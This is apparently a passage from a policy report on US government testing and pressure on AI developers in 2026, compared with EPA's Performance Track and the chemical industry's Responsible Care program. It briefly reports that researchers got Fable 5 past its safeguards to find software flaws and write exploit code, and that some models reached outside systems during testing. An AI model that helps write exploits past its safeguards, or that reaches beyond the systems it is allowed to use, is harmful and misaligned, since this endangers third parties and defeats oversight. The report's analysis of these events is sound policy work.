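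### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much harsher step against Anthropic. The company had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations working on cyber defense.

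At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not give specific details of the security concern.

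Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It called the technique a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat.

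Anthropic was already cooperating when this happened. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had helped Anthropic's own teams test Fable 5's safeguards, for a combined total of thousands of hours. Anthropic also says that CAISI examined both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the shutdown. Fear of official action gives a company a reason to volunteer only if volunteering makes that action less likely, and Anthropic's cooperation did not prevent the shutdown. An untested model might have fared worse, though, and Anthropic's existing contacts probably made the dispute easier to resolve.

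The government relented in stages. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). On June 26, officials allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

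The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* outlines the terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that an export license was no longer necessary, and Anthropic promised in return to look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

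Anthropic published longer commitments. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators, set aside computing power for government testing, and notify officials of serious ways around its safeguards. These promises affect how thoroughly evaluators can test, because they need time, access and computing power to find anything that a developer has missed. The promises do not give evaluators a say over release. The export controls only partly explain the commitments, since Anthropic said that the list combined existing work with new proposals, and it had spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach behind the June order.

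### A request to OpenAI and emails to Meta

OpenAI was next. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed it with Altman and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

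OpenAI agreed to the request, although Altman told employees that the company had made clear this was not its preferred long-term approach. The wider release came about two weeks later, on July 9. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the model since before the directive against Anthropic, and the White House had already previewed the model's capabilities. The directive therefore cannot have started OpenAI's cooperation, but it may well explain why the company accepted a delay that the June order gave nobody the stated legal power to impose.

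Officials were pressing Meta at the same time. By June 24, it was the only major American developer without an agreement to submit models for review, and officials had been urging it by email to join, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). In April, Meta had broken with its tradition of publishing model weights by releasing Muse Spark, a closed model, and it had reasons to guard the design. Quartz (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson told the Times the company hoped "to sign the agreement soon." The Commerce Department told reporters that such discussions were "standard practice" for CAISI, according to Herald Business.

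It is not clear whether Meta later signed with CAISI. The company attended a White House briefing on the voluntary framework in August and signed a separate safety pledge in September, but neither commits it to submitting a model for government testing.

When the government threatens a whole industry with a law, each company can free ride on the others' efforts to avert it, but an export control on Fable 5 hurts only Anthropic. Officials can also single out a holdout more easily once its competitors have signed. In 33/50, the EPA's program for toxic chemicals, the companies that the agency contacted most intensively were the most likely to join, though they were also the biggest polluters. Meta was in a similar position after five agreements with its competitors, because officials could concentrate on it alone.

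The two kinds of pressure also had different results. In early May, when the main worry was a possible general rule, companies signed agreements whose known terms leave them free to release what they like. In June, when officials dealt with one company at a time, OpenAI delayed a launch and Anthropic added safeguards and made new testing commitments. However, political officials made these interventions, and nobody has published a test result that explains why the government was uneasy in May or June and satisfied by July.

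### The dispute over licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the voluntary program "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026). He cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared.

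Ball also predicted that restricting models to about 100 approved companies would "break the AI industry within three to six months," according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Developers earn back most of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, and they are building data centers to serve customers worldwide. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though he said the views were his own. Both models were on general release within two weeks of his essay, so the restrictions did not last long enough to test his prediction.

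The administration says that companies take part by choice. In July the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Altman told CNBC that the talks were "a very productive process." But Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

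Part of the disagreement disappears when the three official actions are taken separately.

| Feature of a license | June order | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duty to comply | No | Yes | No |
| Criteria a company can read | No; the benchmarks are classified | No; the letter gave no details of the concern | None published |
| Official permission before wide release | Not required | Required from June 12 to June 30 | Disputed |

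The administration is right that the order does not create a license. But for 18 days Anthropic did need one to serve foreign users, under export-control powers that do not depend on the order and would remain if Trump withdrew it. Those powers also make a request feel less voluntary to a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product. Ball's description is accurate for Fable 5 in June and plausible for GPT-5.6. It fits less well for a model that does not alarm anyone, because there is no sign that CAISI's ordinary evaluations delay releases.

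The secrecy of the finished framework strengthened the critics' case. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported its completion on August 3. The next day, the White House briefed a group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, and told them it would not publish the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

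Officials may have had a good reason to keep parts of the government's standard secret. If they published a test of hacking ability, developers would know what to prepare for, and attackers might learn what to try. But secrecy weakens the incentive to volunteer. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefing might stay out of the program because they knew too little about it. Even a company that attended cannot easily show customers or the public that it met a standard they aren't allowed to read.

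### The White House Accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had reached outside systems during testing. The administration responded with another voluntary commitment. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord asks each company for four layers of control. First, the company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third,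 an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, which leaves some threat of legislation, but that threat is not very credible when the president praises self-policing. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

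A White House task force took over the follow-up and adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and the standards for internal controls and the board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before anyone has finished the standards the auditors are to apply. The parties had also not fully defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, citing Semafor).

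Outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor by January 1, which they cannot do for a promise to cooperate with testers. But knowing that a company has an auditor tells them little about what the auditor may see, and the Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Whether private auditors could replace government testers

Some critics of the June order would prefer private auditors to government reviews of individual models. Ball proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish safety plans, as some state laws already do. Independent auditors would check whether each company followed its plan, and the government would certify the auditors much as it licenses accountants. He considered the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, the closest existing proposal.

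Auditors who work with a company all year could learn things that CAISI cannot learn by testing a model shortly before launch. They could find out whether the company follows its own rules, what it does with models it uses only internally, and whether it fixed the problems that earlier tests revealed. Ball wanted auditors to examine how companies govern the use of AI to build better AI, which may happen long before any release.

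Government testers have other advantages over private auditors. CAISI can run tests in classified settings and draw on experts from several agencies, which matters for judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A private firm would need security clearances and access to secret threat information to do the same. Under the Accord, the company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticize a client. A certification scheme like Ball's might reduce that problem, but the Accord does not include one.

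Both approaches depend on the same few experts. Paul Roetzer, founder of SmarterX, asked who would choose to audit AI labs instead of working in them, and guessed that the United States has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers. The government is no better placed to recruit them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI Action Plan assigns it. Axios put the center's operating budget at $15 million in July, and the Associated Press gave a lower figure in November. Private auditors could charge the developers and pay higher salaries, so they might grow faster than CAISI.

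An auditor can judge whether a company's testing process is sound, but someone still has to test the models, and none of the Accord's four layers requires a company to let the government do it. A developer could meet every December and January deadline and then withdraw from its CAISI agreement without breaking the Accord. If officials and the public treated an audit as proof of safety, the company would also have less reason to agree to government testing, which is more intrusive.

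## Official recognition: what EPA's Performance Track shows

A government agency can name a company as a partner or a leader without changing any law, and the company can mention this recognition to neighbors, investors and other officials. Much of the evidence on whether such recognition makes firms volunteer comes from Performance Track, which EPA ran from 2000 to 2009 and called its "flagship" voluntary program. The program attracted firms that liked dealing with the government, but EPA could never show that they were the cleanest firms or that the program had made them cleaner.

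### How the program worked

EPA pictured polluters on a bell curve, with a few leaders at one end, a few laggards at the other, and most firms in the middle, obeying the law but doing little more. Performance Track would reward the leaders. Inspectors could then spend more time on the laggards, and firms in the middle would improve to qualify.

Individual plants and other facilities applied, and each had to meet four criteria. It needed an environmental management system, meaning internal procedures for setting goals, checking progress and correcting problems. It also needed a good legal record, though not a perfect one, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. EPA tolerated occasional minor lapses but excluded facilities with three or more significant violations in three years or a recent criminal conviction. The facility also had to keep its local community informed. Finally, it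 had to show past improvements and set four environmental goals for the next three years that went beyond the law, or two if it had fewer than 50 employees.

Facilities chose these goals themselves from EPA's list of categories. EPA said goals should be "significant" but did not define how ambitious they had to be. About 86 percent of the goals members had set by the program's fourth annual report concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials. Coglianese and Nash point out that improvements in most of these areas often save a company money anyway. Members reported on their progress every year and had to reapply after three years.

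EPA admitted three-quarters of applicants, often after helping them correct their applications. Before admitting applicants, it checked their enforcement records with state and federal officials but did not visit their sites. When it visited 24 members in 2003, it found that 15 had substandard management systems, a problem the written applications had rarely revealed. The next year EPA began requiring an independent assessment of each applicant's system, and such problems became less common.

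In return, EPA gave members a flag to fly outside the plant, issued press releases about them and wrote to their elected representatives. Members could use the program's logo, compete for special awards and meet senior officials. EPA also persuaded some investment advisory firms to count membership in their company ratings.

### A little legal relief

Unlike the AI testing agreements, Performance Track offered some legal relief. EPA gave members low priority for routine inspections, which it carries out without suspecting a particular violation. Members could file some air pollution reports less often, and some could store hazardous waste for two or three times the usual period.

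Many members got little of this in practice, because state agencies carry out most inspections and issue most permits. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) found that no state granted all four of the main incentives. It cited an EPA count showing that only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members low inspection priority. Coglianese and Nash put the number at 15 states in September 2006, some with conditions. States had a reason to refuse, since EPA judged their agencies partly by how many inspections they completed. In its *Survey of State Support for Performance-Based Environmental Programs*, based on interviews with officials from 40 states, the Environmental Council of the States complained about this "bean-counting" and urged EPA to provide better incentives faster.

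The relief was also worth little money. In 2004 EPA estimated that it would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years. Coglianese and Nash calculate that this was about $1,350 per facility a year, although dividing the total among the roughly 300 members at the time gives less than $800. Even the higher figure might not have covered the staff time needed for a 29-page application and annual reports.

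Members confirmed in two surveys that EPA commissioned that they had not joined mainly for the relief. About three-quarters of them answered each survey. In 2004 they said their most important reason for joining and staying was a collaborative relationship with EPA and state agencies. In 2006 regulatory incentives came last among twelve possible motives. The program is therefore still useful for understanding AI testing, which offers no legal relief.

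The surveys have limits. They asked members to rate the small incentives EPA offered, so they missed firms that would have joined only for something larger. A good relationship with regulators can also have legal value. Some managers told Coglianese and Nash that they expected to settle any minor violation amicably because they had built up trust. Members of the 33/50 program seem to have had fewer inspections, even though EPA had promised them no relief. A company that says it wants a good relationship may be hoping for similar treatment.

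### What set the joiners apart

Coglianese, Nash and Jennifer Howard-Grenville compared facilities that joined with facilities that did not. They picked five members at random from a group of early joiners in one region and matched each to one that had never applied but was in the same industry and had a similar workforce, legal record and surrounding community. All ten facilities had gone at least two years without a violation, and toxic releases had fallen at nine of them.

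The researchers then interviewed the environmental manager at each plant. Managers at both kinds of plant described similar pressure from regulators, customers and neighbors, but those at member plants had bosses who wanted to take part. Managers at member plants called joining an "easy decision" because they already did most of what EPA required, and they saw membership as "advertising." Managers at the other plants saw the program as a distraction from running the business. "You just can't do everything," one said. They wanted clear minimum standards from the government and had little interest in a partnership.

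Ten plants are too few to generalize from, so Coglianese and Nash also sent a survey to 3,346 facilities (elsewhere in the article they give the number as 3,947). These were all the facilities that had ever applied and a random selection from four industries with many members. They received 678 completed surveys. The table compares applicants, including some that EPA had rejected, with facilities that never applied. Except in the last row, the figures are average ratings, and higher numbers mean more.

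| Survey item | Applicants | Non-applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top management's support for voluntary programs | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Importance of government recognition | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the facility seeks the views of community or environmental groups | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Importance of closer government scrutiny as a cost of joining | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Likelihood of strict regulation in the future | 3.5 | 3.6 |
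| Active in another voluntary program | 75% | 31% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one for future regulation. Of the eight possible benefits of voluntary programs listed in the survey, applicants rated recognition as a top performer highest and exemption from inspections lowest. Non-applicants rated help with compliance problems highest.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that the joiners were "extroverts," organizations that seek out contact with officials and the public. The interviews and the survey support this, but neither shows whether the facilities were outgoing before they joined. Some had been members for years when they answered, and membership may have taught their managers to value recognition. Only a third of the applicants that received the survey replied, as did a fifth of the random sample, and outgoing organizations may be more willing to answer a researcher's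 questionnaire.

The answers on future regulation suggest that fear of new rules did not drive applications to Performance Track, but they are much weaker evidence about AI developers. About 700,000 American facilities were subject to environmental permits, so even a manager who feared new rules could not expect one plant's application to prevent them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so lawmakers would notice if one refused testing.

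### Whether the members were cleaner

EPA called Performance Track members "top performers," but it had no basis for the claim. It collected data on achievements and goals only from applicants, and it did not compare those applicants with other facilities in their industries.

Coglianese and Nash report two partial checks. In two of three statistical models, applicants that EPA admitted released about three million pounds less toxic material on average than those that it rejected or that withdrew. This suggests that EPA chose the better applicants, but it doesn't show how they compared with firms that never applied. In the second check, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton used an EPA model of health risk to rank 129 members against all facilities that reported toxic releases. About 64 percent of the members fell in the riskier half, but the ranking did not adjust for plant size, and a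 large, well-run factory can pose more risk than a small, badly run one. The evidence shows that EPA could not prove members were cleaner than other facilities, but it does not show that they were dirtier.

The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, compared a random sample of 40 members with the averages for their industries. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than average. Of the 35 that had received an inspection, 22 did better than average on every measure of compliance and 13 did worse on at least one. Four members were worse than average on both compliance and toxic releases.

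EPA said these results confirmed that its members "lead their peers." The members do look better than average, but Coglianese and Nash object that being better than average is far from being a top performer. The average may be an especially easy standard to beat for toxic releases, because a few very large polluters can raise an industry's average so much that most of its plants fall below it.

The inspectors also checked whether members kept their promises. Of the 30 facilities in the sample that had finished a three-year term, only two had met all their goals. The rest most commonly met half. Performance on the chosen goals had improved by an average of 16 percent across the 40 facilities, but it had worsened at five of them.

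EPA replied that these were "stretch goals," which it had never expected every member to reach, and that the 30 facilities had met or exceeded half of their 118 goals. This defense is partly fair, since a plant that aims to cut its waste by 30 percent and manages 20 has done more than one that aims for 5 and succeeds. But it also means that meeting a goal is weak evidence of effort, because EPA let each member decide how hard its goals would be. Despite defending the results, EPA accepted all of the inspectors' recommendations.

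Even real improvements might have happened without the program. EPA acknowledged that it could not credit them to Performance Track alone, and managers who found joining easy had often already made the required changes.

### The participation paradox

EPA admitted 783 facilities over the program's life and had 547 members when it closed. Five organizations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, owned 142 of these. EPA recruited hard, with postcards, phone calls and visits to trade shows, and hoped to change American industry as a whole. Coglianese and Nash argue that the program could never have grown large enough to do that, because voluntary programs with larger rewards have fewer members, a pattern they call the participation paradox.

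In their explanation, an agency that wants more members considers offering a bigger reward. If it gives that reward to a company that turns out to be a heavy polluter, Congress and environmental groups will blame the agency. It protects itself by demanding more from applicants and checking them more closely. These stricter requirements and checks discourage companies more than the bigger reward attracts them, so membership falls.

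Performance Track came under this pressure too. In 2005 EPA asked for comments on a plan to expand members' benefits. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to weaker monitoring of companies that had not proved they deserved it, and about 30 other organizations backed him. EPA made only modest changes to the benefits, the main one being to let some members inspect their own hazardous waste tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly.

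Coglianese and Nash compare Performance Track with 33/50 and Project XL. Project XL began in 1995 and let EPA waive almost any rule for a company that could show it would achieve better environmental results with the waiver.

| Program | How a firm joined | Official reward | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33/50 | Sent EPA a letter promising reductions | A certificate and public recognition | Nearly 1,300 companies |
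| Performance Track | Met four criteria and completed a 29-page application | Recognition, lower inspection priority, less paperwork | About 550 facilities |
| Project XL | Negotiated an agreement with EPA and community groups | Exemption from specific rules | About 50 |

33/50 required far less effort than Project XL. Up to 40 percent of the companies in 33/50 received certificates even though EPA could not quantify the reductions they had promised. Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each. After such negotiations, EPA still had to issue a formal regulation for each site.

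Coglianese and Nash also examined 29 EPA partnership programs as they stood in late 2005. They scored each program from 1 to 3 on how hard it was to join and on the benefits it offered. A benefits score of 2 meant public recognition alone, and a 3 usually meant some regulatory relief. Programs with stricter entry had somewhat fewer members. The extremes were SunWise, which sent out educational material about sun protection and had about 13,000 members, and Sustainable Futures, which offered chemical companies quicker regulatory treatment after days of training and had eight.

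State programs based on the same idea show a similar pattern. Eight states had several membership tiers, with more requirements and more benefits at the higher tiers. In Virginia the lowest tier had 150 members and the highest had 38. In Wisconsin the numbers were 82 and 6. North Carolina had 97 in its lowest tier and little more than a dozen in each of the two above it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

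The extra time older programs had to recruit cannot explain the ranking of the three best-known ones. The largest, 33/50, lasted only about five years, while Project XL and Performance Track each ran for about eight. Among the 29 programs, Coglianese and Nash found a slight downward trend after allowing for age.

The growth of an older program weakens the claim that a demanding program must stay small. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run a similar program since 1982. Facilities must pass an on-site inspection to join, and OSHA then takes them off its routine inspection list. After nine years the program had 71 members, far fewer than Performance Track had at the same age. By October 2013 it had 1,588, after OSHA had set recruitment targets for its regional offices. Coglianese and Nash reply that this was still a tiny fraction of American workplaces.

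A more serious problem is that estimates of how many facilities could have joined Performance Track vary widely. About 13 percent of the companies EPA invited to join 33/50 accepted. EPA estimated that about 5,000 facilities met at least some of the basic criteria for Performance Track, according to a figure the inspector general's office took from Coglianese and Nash's earlier work. If that was the real pool, the program's 547 members were about 11 percent of it, and the two programs were almost equally popular. But a 1998 study for a regional forerunner of Performance Track put the number of eligible facilities at more than 100,000, which would make the share about half a percent. The right figure also depends on whether to count plants that could have paid to become eligible. A plant without a management system, for example, could have created one if membership had seemed worth the expense.

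The same problem affects a comparison of the two extremes among the 29 programs. SunWise was aimed at schools and cost them almost nothing, while Sustainable Futures was useful only to companies developing new chemicals. Their memberships would have differed greatly even if the two had been equally easy to join.

The scoring is also crude. More than half of the 29 programs got the middle score for both entry and benefits, and only SunWise got the lowest score for benefits. The scores also reflect what an agency gave up, which may differ from what a firm gained. Performance Track got the top score for benefits because it relaxed some rules, but this was worth at most $1,350 a year to the average member. If firms saw small benefits and demanding entry requirements, their reluctance is hardly a paradox. Coglianese and Nash similarly observe that even a small exemption from the law is a major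 concession for EPA.

The state programs provide a better test, because the tiers within a state share the same agency and roughly the same industries. But any tiered program is likely to have fewer members at the top, since some facilities in the lowest tier are still working toward the next one.

The evidence suggests that the demands of joining Performance Track put firms off, and that the rewards EPA could offer rarely made up for them. Some members that left complained about the reporting burden or said membership brought them too little value. The evidence does not establish that increasing a reward reduces membership.

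### The end of the program

In April 2008, NBC News reported that EPA's Performance Track was rewarding undeserving companies. That December, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* called the program a "charade" and quoted Lisa Jackson, who described it as "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value." Within days, President-elect Obama said he would nominate her to lead EPA. She announced the end of Performance Track in March 2009, less than two months after Obama took office, and it officially closed in May.

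Jackson's official explanation was that the program came from "a different era," but money and staff probably mattered too. Performance Track employed the equivalent of about 28 full-time staff in 2006, and some officials in EPA's regulatory offices doubted that writing special rules for so few plants was worth their time. Companies that had spent years earning EPA's approval lost it when the agency's leadership changed. Members could keep their certificates on display but could no longer call themselves members.

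The RAND Corporation published a more favorable assessment a year later. Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010) judged in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* that the program's concept, design and implementation had "mixed success." They recommended that EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programs, but with narrower aims and new ways to independently validate environmental performance.

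They also criticized EPA for dropping its original plan for a second, more demanding tier. Coglianese and Nash report that without one, a facility earned its recognition simply by getting in, however well it performed afterwards. Both groups faulted how EPA awarded recognition, but RAND thought a better design could fix much of the problem, while Coglianese and Nash expected any such program to remain a modest supplement to regulation.

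### What carries over to AI developers

The membership figures cannot predict how many AI developers will volunteer, because there are so few developers and each negotiates its own terms. A factory that stayed out of Performance Track is also unlikely to have attracted attention, since 52 percent of the nonmembers who responded to Coglianese and Nash's survey had never heard of the program. By contrast, when Meta had no agreement with CAISI in June 2026, officials pressed it to sign and newspapers reported on it. Once nearly every major developer has signed, signing brings little distinction, and avoiding the embarrassment of being the exception may become the stronger motive.

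The political pressure behind the participation paradox could well apply to AI. CAISI gives developers no exemption or immunity, so it has little to defend if one of them later causes harm. If Congress protected tested developers from lawsuits, officials would have to explain why each company deserved that protection, and they would probably demand longer access and stricter tests. Some developers might then decide not to take part. Performance Track could lose a few of its hundreds of small participants with little effect, but one frontier developer can account for a large share of the most capable models. Still, protection from lawsuits could be worth far more to a developer than Performance Track's relief was to a factory, so it might outweigh the extra demands.

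The finding about extroverts is a reason not to treat a testing agreement as a sign of safety. A developer may sign because its leaders value contact with the government, and a rival that avoids such contact may be just as careful. The UK's AI Security Institute avoids one of EPA's mistakes by declining to call any system "safe." AI testers can also run many of the same tests on a rival's model once it is on the market, which allows comparisons that EPA did not make. These comparisons would be less complete because the testers would usually have to leave the rival model's safeguards in place.

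RAND's criticism of recognition for mere acceptance also applies to CAISI's announcements, which name the companies that have signed but omit how long testers had with each model before release and what each company changed as a result. A developer that allows a few days of testing therefore gets the same public credit as one that allows several weeks. If CAISI published those details for each company, developers that wanted official recognition would have a reason to give testers more time and act on their findings.

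## Reputation with customers, investors and rivals

EPA's approval mattered mostly to managers who already valued it. A developer may care more about the opinions of customers choosing between AI models and investors choosing between companies. If these customers and investors prefer developers that let governments test their models, a developer has a reason to volunteer even when no official is threatening it. Economists have a simple argument for why that preference could be powerful, but it assumes that people can read the test results.

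### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers will suspect the worst of a seller who stays silent about its product's quality. The argument assumes that the seller knows how good the product is and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers know this.

Suppose buyers would value three AI developers' models at 90, 60 and 30 if they knew how safe each one was. (The numbers are invented.) Each developer has a test result it could publish. If all three stay silent, buyers cannot tell them apart and pay the average, 60. The best developer therefore publishes its result and gets 90. Buyers now know that the silent developers are the other two, worth 45 on average, so the middle developer publishes as well and gets 60. Only the worst stays silent, and buyers pay it 30, the same as if it had published. Buyers end up knowing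 how safe all three models are, although no law required the developers to publish.

The table shows what each developer receives, after its costs, when the conditions change.

| Case | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All have results and can publish for free | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Publishing costs 20 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Only half of developers have results, and buyers don't know which half | 90 | 60 | 52.5 |
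| Results are secret, signing up for a test costs 5, and all sign | 55 | 55 | 55 |

In the second row, the middle developer would gain only 15 by publishing, so it stays silent and buyers cannot tell it from the worst. The third row assumes a larger industry, split equally among the three levels, and shows the payments to developers that have results. A silent developer there may never have been tested, so buyers judge silence less harshly. Three-quarters of the silent developers are untested and worth 60 on average, and a quarter are hiding the worst result, which gives a price of 52.5.

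In the last row, buyers see only who signed. If they assume that any developer that refuses is the worst, they will pay it 30, so all three sign. Buyers learn nothing, and each developer is 5 worse off than without the testing program.

Government testing of AI is closest to the last row. CAISI announces which developers have signed, but a developer that did well on the classified benchmarks may be unable to tell its customers. Even a published result can be hard to interpret. A finding that a model is very good at breaking into computer systems would alarm a hospital but appeal to a company that wants to test its own defenses. Good results also help a developer win customers only if buyers care about what the test measures, and many of the people a misused model could harm are not the developer's customers.

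### Responsible Care and the shared badge

Outsiders could see which companies belonged to Responsible Care, a program run by the American chemical industry, but not how well each member behaved. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

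The association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes did not require any specific cut in pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

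King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, tested whether this was enough. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Membership in the program grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each facility's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect for a facility of its size and type. They also asked business students which companies they recognized, to measure each company's visibility.

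Large and well-known companies and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership acts as a "smoke screen." When all members share the same label, outsiders find it harder to pick out the poor performers, who can also point to their membership if something goes wrong.

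After joining Responsible Care, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study is therefore better evidence that the program did not speed up members' reductions than that it slowed them.

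The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the public's attention to the companies outside it. Other pressures that began in the same years, including EPA's 33/50 program, could also explain the change.

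They concluded that a voluntary program may need "informed outsiders" who can see how each company performs and punish those that do badly. The nuclear power industry's own safety institute had something like this, twice giving its findings about a plant to the federal regulator, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. CAISI and UK AISI are better informed than anyone who watched the chemical companies, because they examine the product themselves. But they cannot punish a developer, and customers who could take their business elsewhere see little of what the testers know.

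### Scoring the White House commitments

AI companies have had a shared credential since 2023, when the Biden White House persuaded fifteen of them to make eight voluntary commitments. These included letting outsiders test their models for dangers, sharing information about risks with governments, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Apple signed in July 2024.

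In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if its own publications showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

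The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple scored lowest with 13.3. A customer could therefore learn very little about what a company had done from the fact that it had signed.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting threats from its own staff. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Companies did second worst, at 34.4 percent, on paying outsiders to report flaws.

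The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent. The gap resembles the one between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, but some of it probably reflects the kinds of company in each group. The second group included firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, and Wang and colleagues think some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

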